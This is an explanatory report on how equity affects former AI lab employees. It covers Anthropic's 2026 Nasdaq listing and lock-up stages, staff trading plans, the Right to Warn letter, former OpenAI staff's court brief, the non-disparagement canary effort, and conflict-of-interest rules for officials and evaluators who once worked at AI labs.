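The votes matter because of how the company is governed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, is meant to keep the company to its public mission. It elects most of the directors, four of the seven according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders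 and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust.

If that is right, staff have a part in the most important check on the company's management. The shares are for employees, so someone who resigns over safety would probably lose their vote. They would lose no money, but one more of the people most worried about the company's direction would have no say in decisions about the trust.

Former staff keep a vote if they hold Class A shares, the ordinary stock that the public can buy, but the founders' 50.1% of the vote outweighs all their votes combined. They still have more rights than former OpenAI staff did under the 2023 agreement, which took away both their vote and their right to inspect the company's books. Former Anthropic employees can now read the same published accounts as any other shareholder.

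### The listing and the lock-up

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the company priced them at $83. They opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. At the opening price, the company was worth more than $2 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

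Most existing holders had accepted a lock-up of up to 180 days, but Anthropic divided it into stages, and current and former staff were among the first who could sell. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* described the schedule from the preliminary prospectus, and *Anthropic Aktie* later gave calendar dates and slightly different share counts. The table shows the main stages, using the later figures where they exist.

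| Date | Who can sell | Maximum number of shares |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | Current and former employees and consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders, up to 10% of their holdings | 315 million |
| December 15, 2026 | Smaller shareholders | 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | Smaller shareholders | 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | Smaller shareholders | 353 million |
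| February 2, 2027 | Smaller shareholders | 353 million |
| Second trading day after the 2026 annual results | Several groups, including employees for a further 35% | 1.7 billion |
| Second trading day after the first-quarter 2027 results, or May 17, 2027 if earlier | Most remaining holders, and the founders for up to 29% | 3.0 billion |
| Second trading day after the third-quarter 2027 results, or 365 days after the prospectus if earlier | The founders and the largest holders | 1.9 billion |

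Smaller releases follow the results announcements in between. All the figures are upper limits, since nobody has to sell.

The winter dates appear to be mainly for outside investors. Gulf News described the December release as the first for investors with less than 0.5% of the company, and Mint's account of what staff can sell lists no release between the 10% on the first day and the 35% after the first results. Those results cover the last quarter of 2026 and come out with the annual accounts.

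The first-day figure also gives a rough idea of how much the staff own. If 315 million shares is a tenth of this group's holding, the group owns about 3.15 billion shares, worth around $260 billion at the listing price. That is close to a quarter of the 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the listing. Selling them all at once would have overwhelmed an offering of 980 million shares, so the company and its banks had an ordinary commercial reason to let staff sell in stages.

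The lock-up was stricter for the founders than for ordinary staff, who could sell a larger fraction of their holdings, and sooner. The founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering for close to $2 billion, which was little more than 1% of their combined stake. They cannot sell any more until May 2027 or shortly before, and most of their stock stays locked for up to a year.

### What one former employee could sell

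Suppose a former Anthropic employee had 2,500 vested shares on the day of the listing, worth $207,500 at $83. They could have sold 250 of them on the first day, for about $24,300 at the closing price.

After the annual results, the former employee could probably sell another 875 shares. Mint describes the 35% release as applying to employees, but the prospectus grouped former staff with current staff for the first day, which suggests that the same terms apply to them later. The remaining 1,375 shares would be released from the lock-up by May 17, 2027 at the latest.

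They bear the risk that the price falls until then. By November 24 the shares had dropped as low as $80.01, below the offering price. At that price, the 2,250 shares the employee still held were worth about $180,000, down from about $218,600 at the close on the first day. The employee could not have avoided the loss, because the lock-up stopped them from selling more than a tenth.

Unlike a former OpenAI employee, however, they know when they can sell, and they need nobody's permission once the lock-up ends.

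### Trading plans for current staff

Current Anthropic employees face an extra restriction. After using the first two opportunities to sell, most can sell only through a 10b5-1 plan, a written instruction that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. SEC Rule 10b5-1 protects people who sell under such plans from accusations of insider trading. Mint reported that the SEC requires at least 30 days between setting up a plan and the first sale, and that Anthropic makes many employees wait 60.

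An employee who signed a 60-day plan on March 1, 2027 could sell from April 30. If the company had a serious safety failure in late March and the price halved, the employee could not immediately change the plan.

Most large technology companies instead use blackout periods, which bar staff from trading around results announcements but otherwise let them sell when they like. Teresa Greenip, who advises Anthropic employees at the wealth manager Aspiriant, told Business Insider that the stricter system could make it easier for executives to discuss internal financial information with staff. Employees who already have fixed plans cannot act on what they hear.

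This reason is weaker for former staff, who stop receiving inside information when they leave. Someone who has just resigned may still know unpublished facts that would move the share price, and insider-trading law applies to them even if the company's policy does not. For example, a researcher who quit over an undisclosed security problem could break the law by selling shares before the problem became public. Disclosing the problem might remove that obstacle but could breach the confidentiality agreement.

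### What the public market changes

Once the lock-up ends, Anthropic can no longer keep a critic from selling shares. It does not choose the buyers, the price or the date, and a sale on the exchange does not depend on whether the seller signed anything on leaving. A former employee in a dispute with the company could also sell shares to pay a lawyer, which would have been much harder when nobody could buy the stock.

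A market price also prevents arguments about what the stock is worth, such as the one over the $0 value on OpenAI staff's tax forms. Donors can give listed shares without waiting for a company-run donation round.

The listing does not change the agreements people have signed, including confidentiality agreements and the mutual non-disparagement agreements that Anthropic said it would honour. Staff who leave before a vesting date still forfeit their unvested equity, and at a listed company they can see the exact dollar value of what they lose.

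A stock market listing also doesn't stop a company from reclaiming stock if its contracts allow it. LKQ, the car-parts company that sued its former plant manager over his stock, was listed on the Nasdaq. Delaware law, which applied in that case, also governs Anthropic as a corporation.

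## Former staff as critics, witnesses and advisers

Stock in an AI lab can make a former employee less independent in three ways. They may fear that the company will take the stock back. They may need its permission to sell or donate the stock. And they gain when the company's value rises, even if the company never threatens them.

### How each channel works

Cancellation and exclusion from sales are aimed at one person and can affect all of that person's equity. The employee in the earlier examples has 2,500 vested units, worth about $1.72 million at OpenAI's August 2026 price. If they think a critical interview carries a 2% chance of cancellation, its expected cost to them is about $34,000. The risk of being excluded from sales can have a similar effect, even if no one makes an explicit threat.

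One person's words rarely change the value of the company, or of their stake in it. If the same interview cut OpenAI's value by 0.01%, or about $85 million, the employee would lose $172. An official with the same stake whose decision cut the value by 5% would lose about $86,000. The direct loss is therefore trivial for most critics but large for people who make decisions about the company. The stake may still affect a critic's judgement, because someone with most of their savings in one company has a reason to want to believe that it is well run.

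The table shows how far each change frees the holder.

| Change | Fear of losing the stock | Need for permission | Gain when the value rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company gives up clawbacks | Ends | Remains | Remains |
| The company lists, with a lock-up | Depends on the stock plan | Becomes a wait for set dates | Remains |
| The lock-up ends | Depends on the stock plan | Ends | Remains |
| The holder sells everything | Ends, unless the contract reaches the sale proceeds | Ends | Ends |
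| The holder donates everything | Mostly ends | Ends | Ends, though the donor may still want the charity's shares to rise |

OpenAI's May 2024 promise not to cancel vested units therefore left two of the three channels open. A listing makes the biggest difference to the need for permission, because a lock-up applies equally to critics and loyal former colleagues. But a former Anthropic employee who keeps their shares after May 2027 will still gain when the company does well.

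### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's memo to former staff, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. They argued that staff are among the few people who can hold the labs to account while governments do not, and that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing it. They asked companies to accept four principles:

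1. No agreement may forbid criticism about risks, and the company may not punish such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. Current and former staff get an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation.
3. Staff may raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. The company does not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

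The word "hindering" in the first request is broad enough to cover exclusion from tender offers as well as cancellation. OpenAI had not yet promised former staff equal access to these sales, so they could still be excluded. The other three requests are mainly about confidentiality and retaliation at work, which would have mattered even to staff who owned no stock.

Six of the thirteen signed anonymously:

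| Signers | By name | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI staff | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI staff | 5 | 2 |
| Current and former Google DeepMind staff | 2 | 0 |

Current OpenAI staff could lose their jobs and their unvested stock, which OpenAI's promise about vested units did not protect. It is harder to explain why the two former employees stayed anonymous, since OpenAI had just told most people in their position that they could speak. They may have worried about the next tender offer, had a new employer who disliked publicity, or had friends still at OpenAI. With numbers this small, the table suggests only that current staff felt more exposed than former staff.

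Jacob Hilton, one of the named signers, had recently declared a financial interest in OpenAI in a LessWrong comment. Kokotajlo probably still had his units, because OpenAI dropped its threat before his deadline. The other three former OpenAI staff who signed by name were William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The letter did not disclose any signer's holdings.

Saunders's case allows a rare before-and-after comparison. *OpenAI Exodus* dates his resignation to February 15, 2024, and he would not explain it at the time. Less than four months later, he signed the letter under his own name. In between, OpenAI released former staff from their exit terms, so those terms may explain his earlier silence. But by June he also had co-signers, press attention and possibly legal help. *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (Frazier, Lessig and Patja, 2024) reports that Lawrence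 Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented some of the signers.

Some readers thought the signers had little to reveal. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) pointed out that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. If so, the letter would have been just as vague had the signers held no stock.

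### The April 2025 court brief

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, represented by Lessig, asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company. They argued that the nonprofit parent would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it gave up control of the business, according to NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case against startup's effort to transform*. They also wrote that the change would betray employees and donors who had relied on OpenAI's commitments.

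All twelve former staff who filed the brief gave their names. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright had also signed the "Right to Warn" letter openly. Courts rarely let people file a brief anonymously, so anyone who wanted to stay hidden would not have taken part. The named signatures are therefore not evidence that former staff had become less afraid since June 2024, when two signed the letter anonymously.

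Todor Markov, whose declaration accused Altman of lying, told the press that much of his savings was in OpenAI stock. NBC San Diego quoted the group as describing its interest in the case as having helped shape OpenAI's mission and structure. That description did not include who owned stock or how much.

Signatories who held OpenAI units were acting against their financial interest. OpenAI had told the court that investors could withhold money, or demand it back with interest, if the company failed to simplify its structure, so helping to block the change risked lowering the price of their own units. This makes their criticism more credible, because people seldom exaggerate a complaint that could cost them money. Holding units may still have deterred other former staff from signing.

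The same month, ten former OpenAI employees signed *Not for Private Gain* (2025), a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring. Five of them also put their names to the brief. In all, 18 former employees put their names to at least one of the three documents. One of them, Page Hedley, left in 2018, before OpenAI created the for-profit company whose units it later granted to staff. Length of service alone does not show which of the others still held equity.

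### An attempt to list who was free to speak

In the days after OpenAI's May 2024 memo, few former staff said publicly that the company had released them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, tried to find out who was still bound by the exit terms. It gave an incomplete list of former employees, compiled partly from public data, and invited anyone not subject to the terms to say so in a comment or by email. The answers were recorded in a spreadsheet.

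The name comes from the warrant canary. An internet company that could receive a secret government order for customer data publishes a statement that it has never had one. If an order arrives, the company deletes the statement, so readers can infer that one came. In the LessWrong version, nobody had made a statement in advance, so the method relied instead on people who were free to speak doing so, until the silence of the rest became noticeable.

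More than 500 people on the list might have signed the exit agreement, and the post reported that five had publicly confirmed their release. It counted seven in total who said they were not subject to the terms, including Kokotajlo and three others who had never signed or had never received the agreement. (These counts do not quite fit together, since four of the seven leaves only three who could have been released. The writers edited the post as replies arrived, which may explain the mismatch.)

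The figure of 500 overstates how many people had signed. The post originally highlighted several former employees in influential jobs, and four of them replied. Three said they had never signed, and the fourth, Beth Barnes, said OpenAI had recently released her from the agreement. People who never signed had the least to fear from replying, so their share of the whole list is probably lower than three in four, but the replies still show that being on the list was weak evidence of having signed.

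Silence was weak evidence too. Suppose that 10% of the people listed were still bound, that bound people never replied, and that each free person replied with probability *p*. The chance that a silent person was bound is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × (1 − *p*)).

| Free people who reply | Chance that a silent person is bound |
|---|---|
| 1.4% (seven in 500) | 10.1% |
| 50% | 18.2% |
| 90% | 52.6% |

At the actual response rate, someone's silence hardly changed the odds. The method would have worked only if nearly every free person had replied.

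Former staff had good reasons to stay quiet even after OpenAI's release email. One early employee wrote that the email left them in an awkward position because they were still bound not to reveal that the agreement existed. OpenAI gave them permission to mention it when they asked, but they thought others might not have asked. Hilton suggested that some people were still deciding what to say, that most did not want to join a public controversy, and that those with nothing bad to say about OpenAI might not think the matter important.

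Kelsey Piper, whose reporting had exposed the terms, joined the discussion and said she was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone. About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed before the release later told her they had received it, and many others had confirmed it since. People who signed before 2019 did not always get the email, but those she knew of got a release when they asked. She named one exception, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had a mutual agreement, and thought Anthropic's leaders probably had one too. Her evidence is better than the spreadsheet's because she was in touch with people who would not comment publicly, but it is still limited to people willing to talk to a reporter.

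### Whether money explains the silence

One argument that money kept people quiet is that OpenAI would have had little reason to threaten departing staff's units if the threat had no effect. Another is based on events in November 2023, when most employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman. Platformer noted that the company's commercial prospects had made their equity worth millions. But those employees may also have been loyal to Altman or afraid that the company would collapse, and as current staff they had jobs at stake.

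Barnes, by contrast, signed the release when she left but wrote that it never occurred to her that OpenAI could take her equity or stop her from selling it. She could not recall financial penalties affecting her decisions. She thought the agreement probably had some effect on her, because she wanted labs to trust her to keep her word. She still believed that many researchers, including herself, had felt unable to criticise labs honestly outside a small circle. She blamed confidentiality agreements, the labs' informal power over collaborators and friends, and researchers' wish to remain neutral experts. Her account is direct testimony from someone who signed, but it is one person's recollection, and people do not always know what influences them.

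The view that money has little effect rests on critics who held stock. Markov, Hilton and probably Kokotajlo all spoke against OpenAI while they had something to lose. In July 2026 Andrew Ho, who had just left OpenAI after eight months, publicly advised his former colleagues to sell stock when they could because he thought the labs were overvalued. He had about $700,000 of shares that he could not sell until OpenAI listed and its lock-up ended, according to *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026). Ho thought the valuation could plausibly fall by 50%, which would cost him about $350,000.

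Ho's case is less straightforward than it looks. He was starting a business to sell training data to the labs, and his argument that the easy gains in AI were running out was also an argument for his product. He was also criticising OpenAI's price, which is less risky than accusing its managers of neglecting safety. His situation does show one effect of OpenAI ending its twelve-month vesting cliff. Under the cliff, he would have left with no stock to worry about, like Jacob Coxon at Anthropic. The change was generous to people who leave early, but it also gave them a reason to care about the company's goodwill.

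A count of critics who hold stock does not measure how many other holders stayed silent. Eighteen named critics are under 4% of a list of about 500 former staff. If only 20 people had serious criticisms, nearly all of them spoke, but if 200 did, most kept quiet. Nobody knows which number is closer to the truth, and some of the 18 may have held no stock.

Former staff understand the company better than outsiders do, and holding stock may give them a reason to want it to behave well, at least where a scandal or an accident would hurt the share price. But their knowledge comes from having worked there, and a former employee without stock knows just as much. Under the 2023 agreement, holding units did not even give people access to the company's books.

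The financial incentive is also weaker than it sounds, because a shareholder can lose only the shares. Suppose a hasty product launch has a 90% chance of raising OpenAI's value by 30%, and a 10% chance of causing an accident that ruins the company and harms the public. The employee with $1.72 million of units would gain about $292,000 on average from the launch (0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17). Someone with nearly all their savings in OpenAI might still oppose it for fear of losing them. But a diversified shareholder would have a financial reason to accept it, even though other people would bear most of the harm. Shareholders also have reason to prefer that the company fix its problems quietly, even when the public would be better off knowing about them.

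Public statements by former staff cannot settle how much each of these views explains. One participant in the LessWrong discussion asked how anyone could get evidence that the agreement had influenced a signer, since from outside a person who withholds criticism looks the same as one who has none. Another suggested looking for someone who had to judge OpenAI, made a bland statement, and later turned out to have withheld something bad because of the non-disparagement agreement rather than ordinary confidentiality. That could expose individual cases, but only if the withheld information came out.

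Comparing the same people before and after they sell their stock would be more informative. If former staff became more critical in the months after the October 2025 tender offer, and those who sold changed more than those who kept their stock, money would be a likely cause. But OpenAI does not publish who sold. The expiry of Anthropic's lock-up in 2027 might allow a rougher test, although much else could change in the same months.

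### Former staff who judge the labs

Non-disparagement agreements matter more when a former employee's job is to judge the company. An early version of the LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counted at least 12 former OpenAI employees in AI policy and 6 in safety evaluation, including Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the UK AI Safety Institute, and Paul Christiano, then head of safety at its American counterpart. Neither had publicly said whether they had signed such an agreement, and the list gave no evidence that they had.

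Hilton thought the concern was overstated. He argued that officials and evaluators already avoid attacking companies in public so as not to seem partisan, and that several of these jobs require people to give up or donate their equity. Other participants replied that most jobs outside government probably have no such equity rule, and that the public should not have to rely on someone's assurance that a contract never influenced them. The reply is especially convincing for evaluators, because an unfavourable test result can damage a company as much as an insult.

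The usual remedies are for an official or evaluator to disclose the stock, stay out of decisions that affect the company (recusal), or get rid of the stock (divestment).

Disclosure is easy, and it lets readers discount what an equity holder says. Hilton ended one of his comments by noting that he had a financial interest in OpenAI and had until recently been bound by an exit agreement. Before May 2024 he could have disclosed only the financial interest, because the agreement required its terms to be kept secret. An employer checking a former OpenAI researcher for conflicts could therefore have learned about the stock but not what the researcher had promised in order to keep it. Disclosure also leaves the incentive in place, so it suits a commentator better than someone who decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

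Barnes, who leads research at METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do, sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a real or apparent conflict with that work. (*Which of the names below will I receive significant evidence*, a prediction market about the list, links her to the comment that describes the sale.) She would have sold sooner, but OpenAI offered few opportunities. It also refused to let her donate the units, put them in a donor-advised fund or give them to another employee. In September 2021 she had made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity. The pledge reduced her personal stake in OpenAI's value, but she still depended on the company for a chance to sell.

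A grant-maker's conflict of interest may come through family. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and once sat on OpenAI's board, has disclosed that he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and has a financial interest in both companies through her. A funder in that position who pays for research on AI risk could help or hurt a company in which the family owns stock. Disclosure lets applicants and the public see the conflict, but the funder would also need to stay out of decisions on grants that directly concern either company.

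Former staff who become journalists face a similar problem, because many newsrooms do not let reporters cover companies in which they own stock. A former OpenAI researcher working there with shares they could not sell would be unable to cover OpenAI, which might be the subject they know best. Writing a guest column is easier, because the editor can disclose the shareholding beside the author's name.

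### The US rule for officials

Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, a criminal law, bars executive-branch employees from taking part personally and substantially in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their financial interests. The interests of a spouse, a minor child or an organisation that the employee serves as a director also count. A particular matter can be a contract, an investigation or a rule aimed at a narrow group, such as the developers of the largest AI models, but is usually not a broad policy for the whole economy. A breach can lead to a year in prison, or five if it is wilful.

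The regulations under the law exempt small holdings, but in practice only if the shares are listed. An official with $10,000 of Anthropic shares, which now trade on the Nasdaq, could work on a contract with Anthropic, because the limit for such matters is $15,000. An official with the same amount of stock in OpenAI, which is private, would need a waiver to work on an OpenAI contract. An agency can grant one if it finds the interest too small to affect the person's work, but that would be difficult to show for someone with most of their savings in the company.

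An official with listed shares can resolve a conflict of interest by selling them. When an agency orders an official to divest, federal ethics rules normally allow no more than 90 days, or longer in cases of unusual hardship. OpenAI's recent tender offers have been about ten months apart. Suppose the employee with 2,500 units had joined a federal agency in September 2026, just after the August buyback. If no tender offer comes before the expected listing, they might be unable to sell freely until late December 2027. For about fifteen months, they would have to stay out of matters affecting OpenAI, ask the company to approve a private sale or donation, or give up about $1.72 million.

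A blind trust, in which an independent trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what the trust holds, would not help much. The official would know that the trust held OpenAI stock until the trustee sold it, and the trustee would face the same restrictions. OpenAI would also have to agree to the transfer into the trust.

By approving or refusing a former employee's stock sale, OpenAI could decide how soon that person, now a government official, was free to work on OpenAI matters. It could approve a sympathetic official's sale quickly and delay a critic's. No case of this has become public, and a refusal might reflect the company's normal rules. An agency could limit the problem by asking recruits from AI labs about their stock before it assigns their duties.

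Officials whom the government requires to sell their equity can obtain a certificate of divestiture, which postpones capital gains tax if they put the money into Treasury securities or a diversified fund within 60 days. Temporary advisers classed as special government employees do not qualify. The certificate does not postpone income tax on restricted stock units, so it would help OpenAI's newer staff less than holders of the old units.

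Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later joined the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models for the government. In September 2026 he joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is a non-voting observer there.

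He remains a senior technical adviser at CAISI. The Foundation said he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. The wider recusal makes sense because a poor result for a competitor could help OpenAI. Section 208 would probably require much of the recusal even if he owned no OpenAI stock, because he is a director of the Foundation, which has a large stake in the company. The Foundation did not disclose whether he still holds equity from his time as an employee. His past government work included evaluating advanced models and their national security risks, so CAISI can no longer use him for one of the main things he did there.
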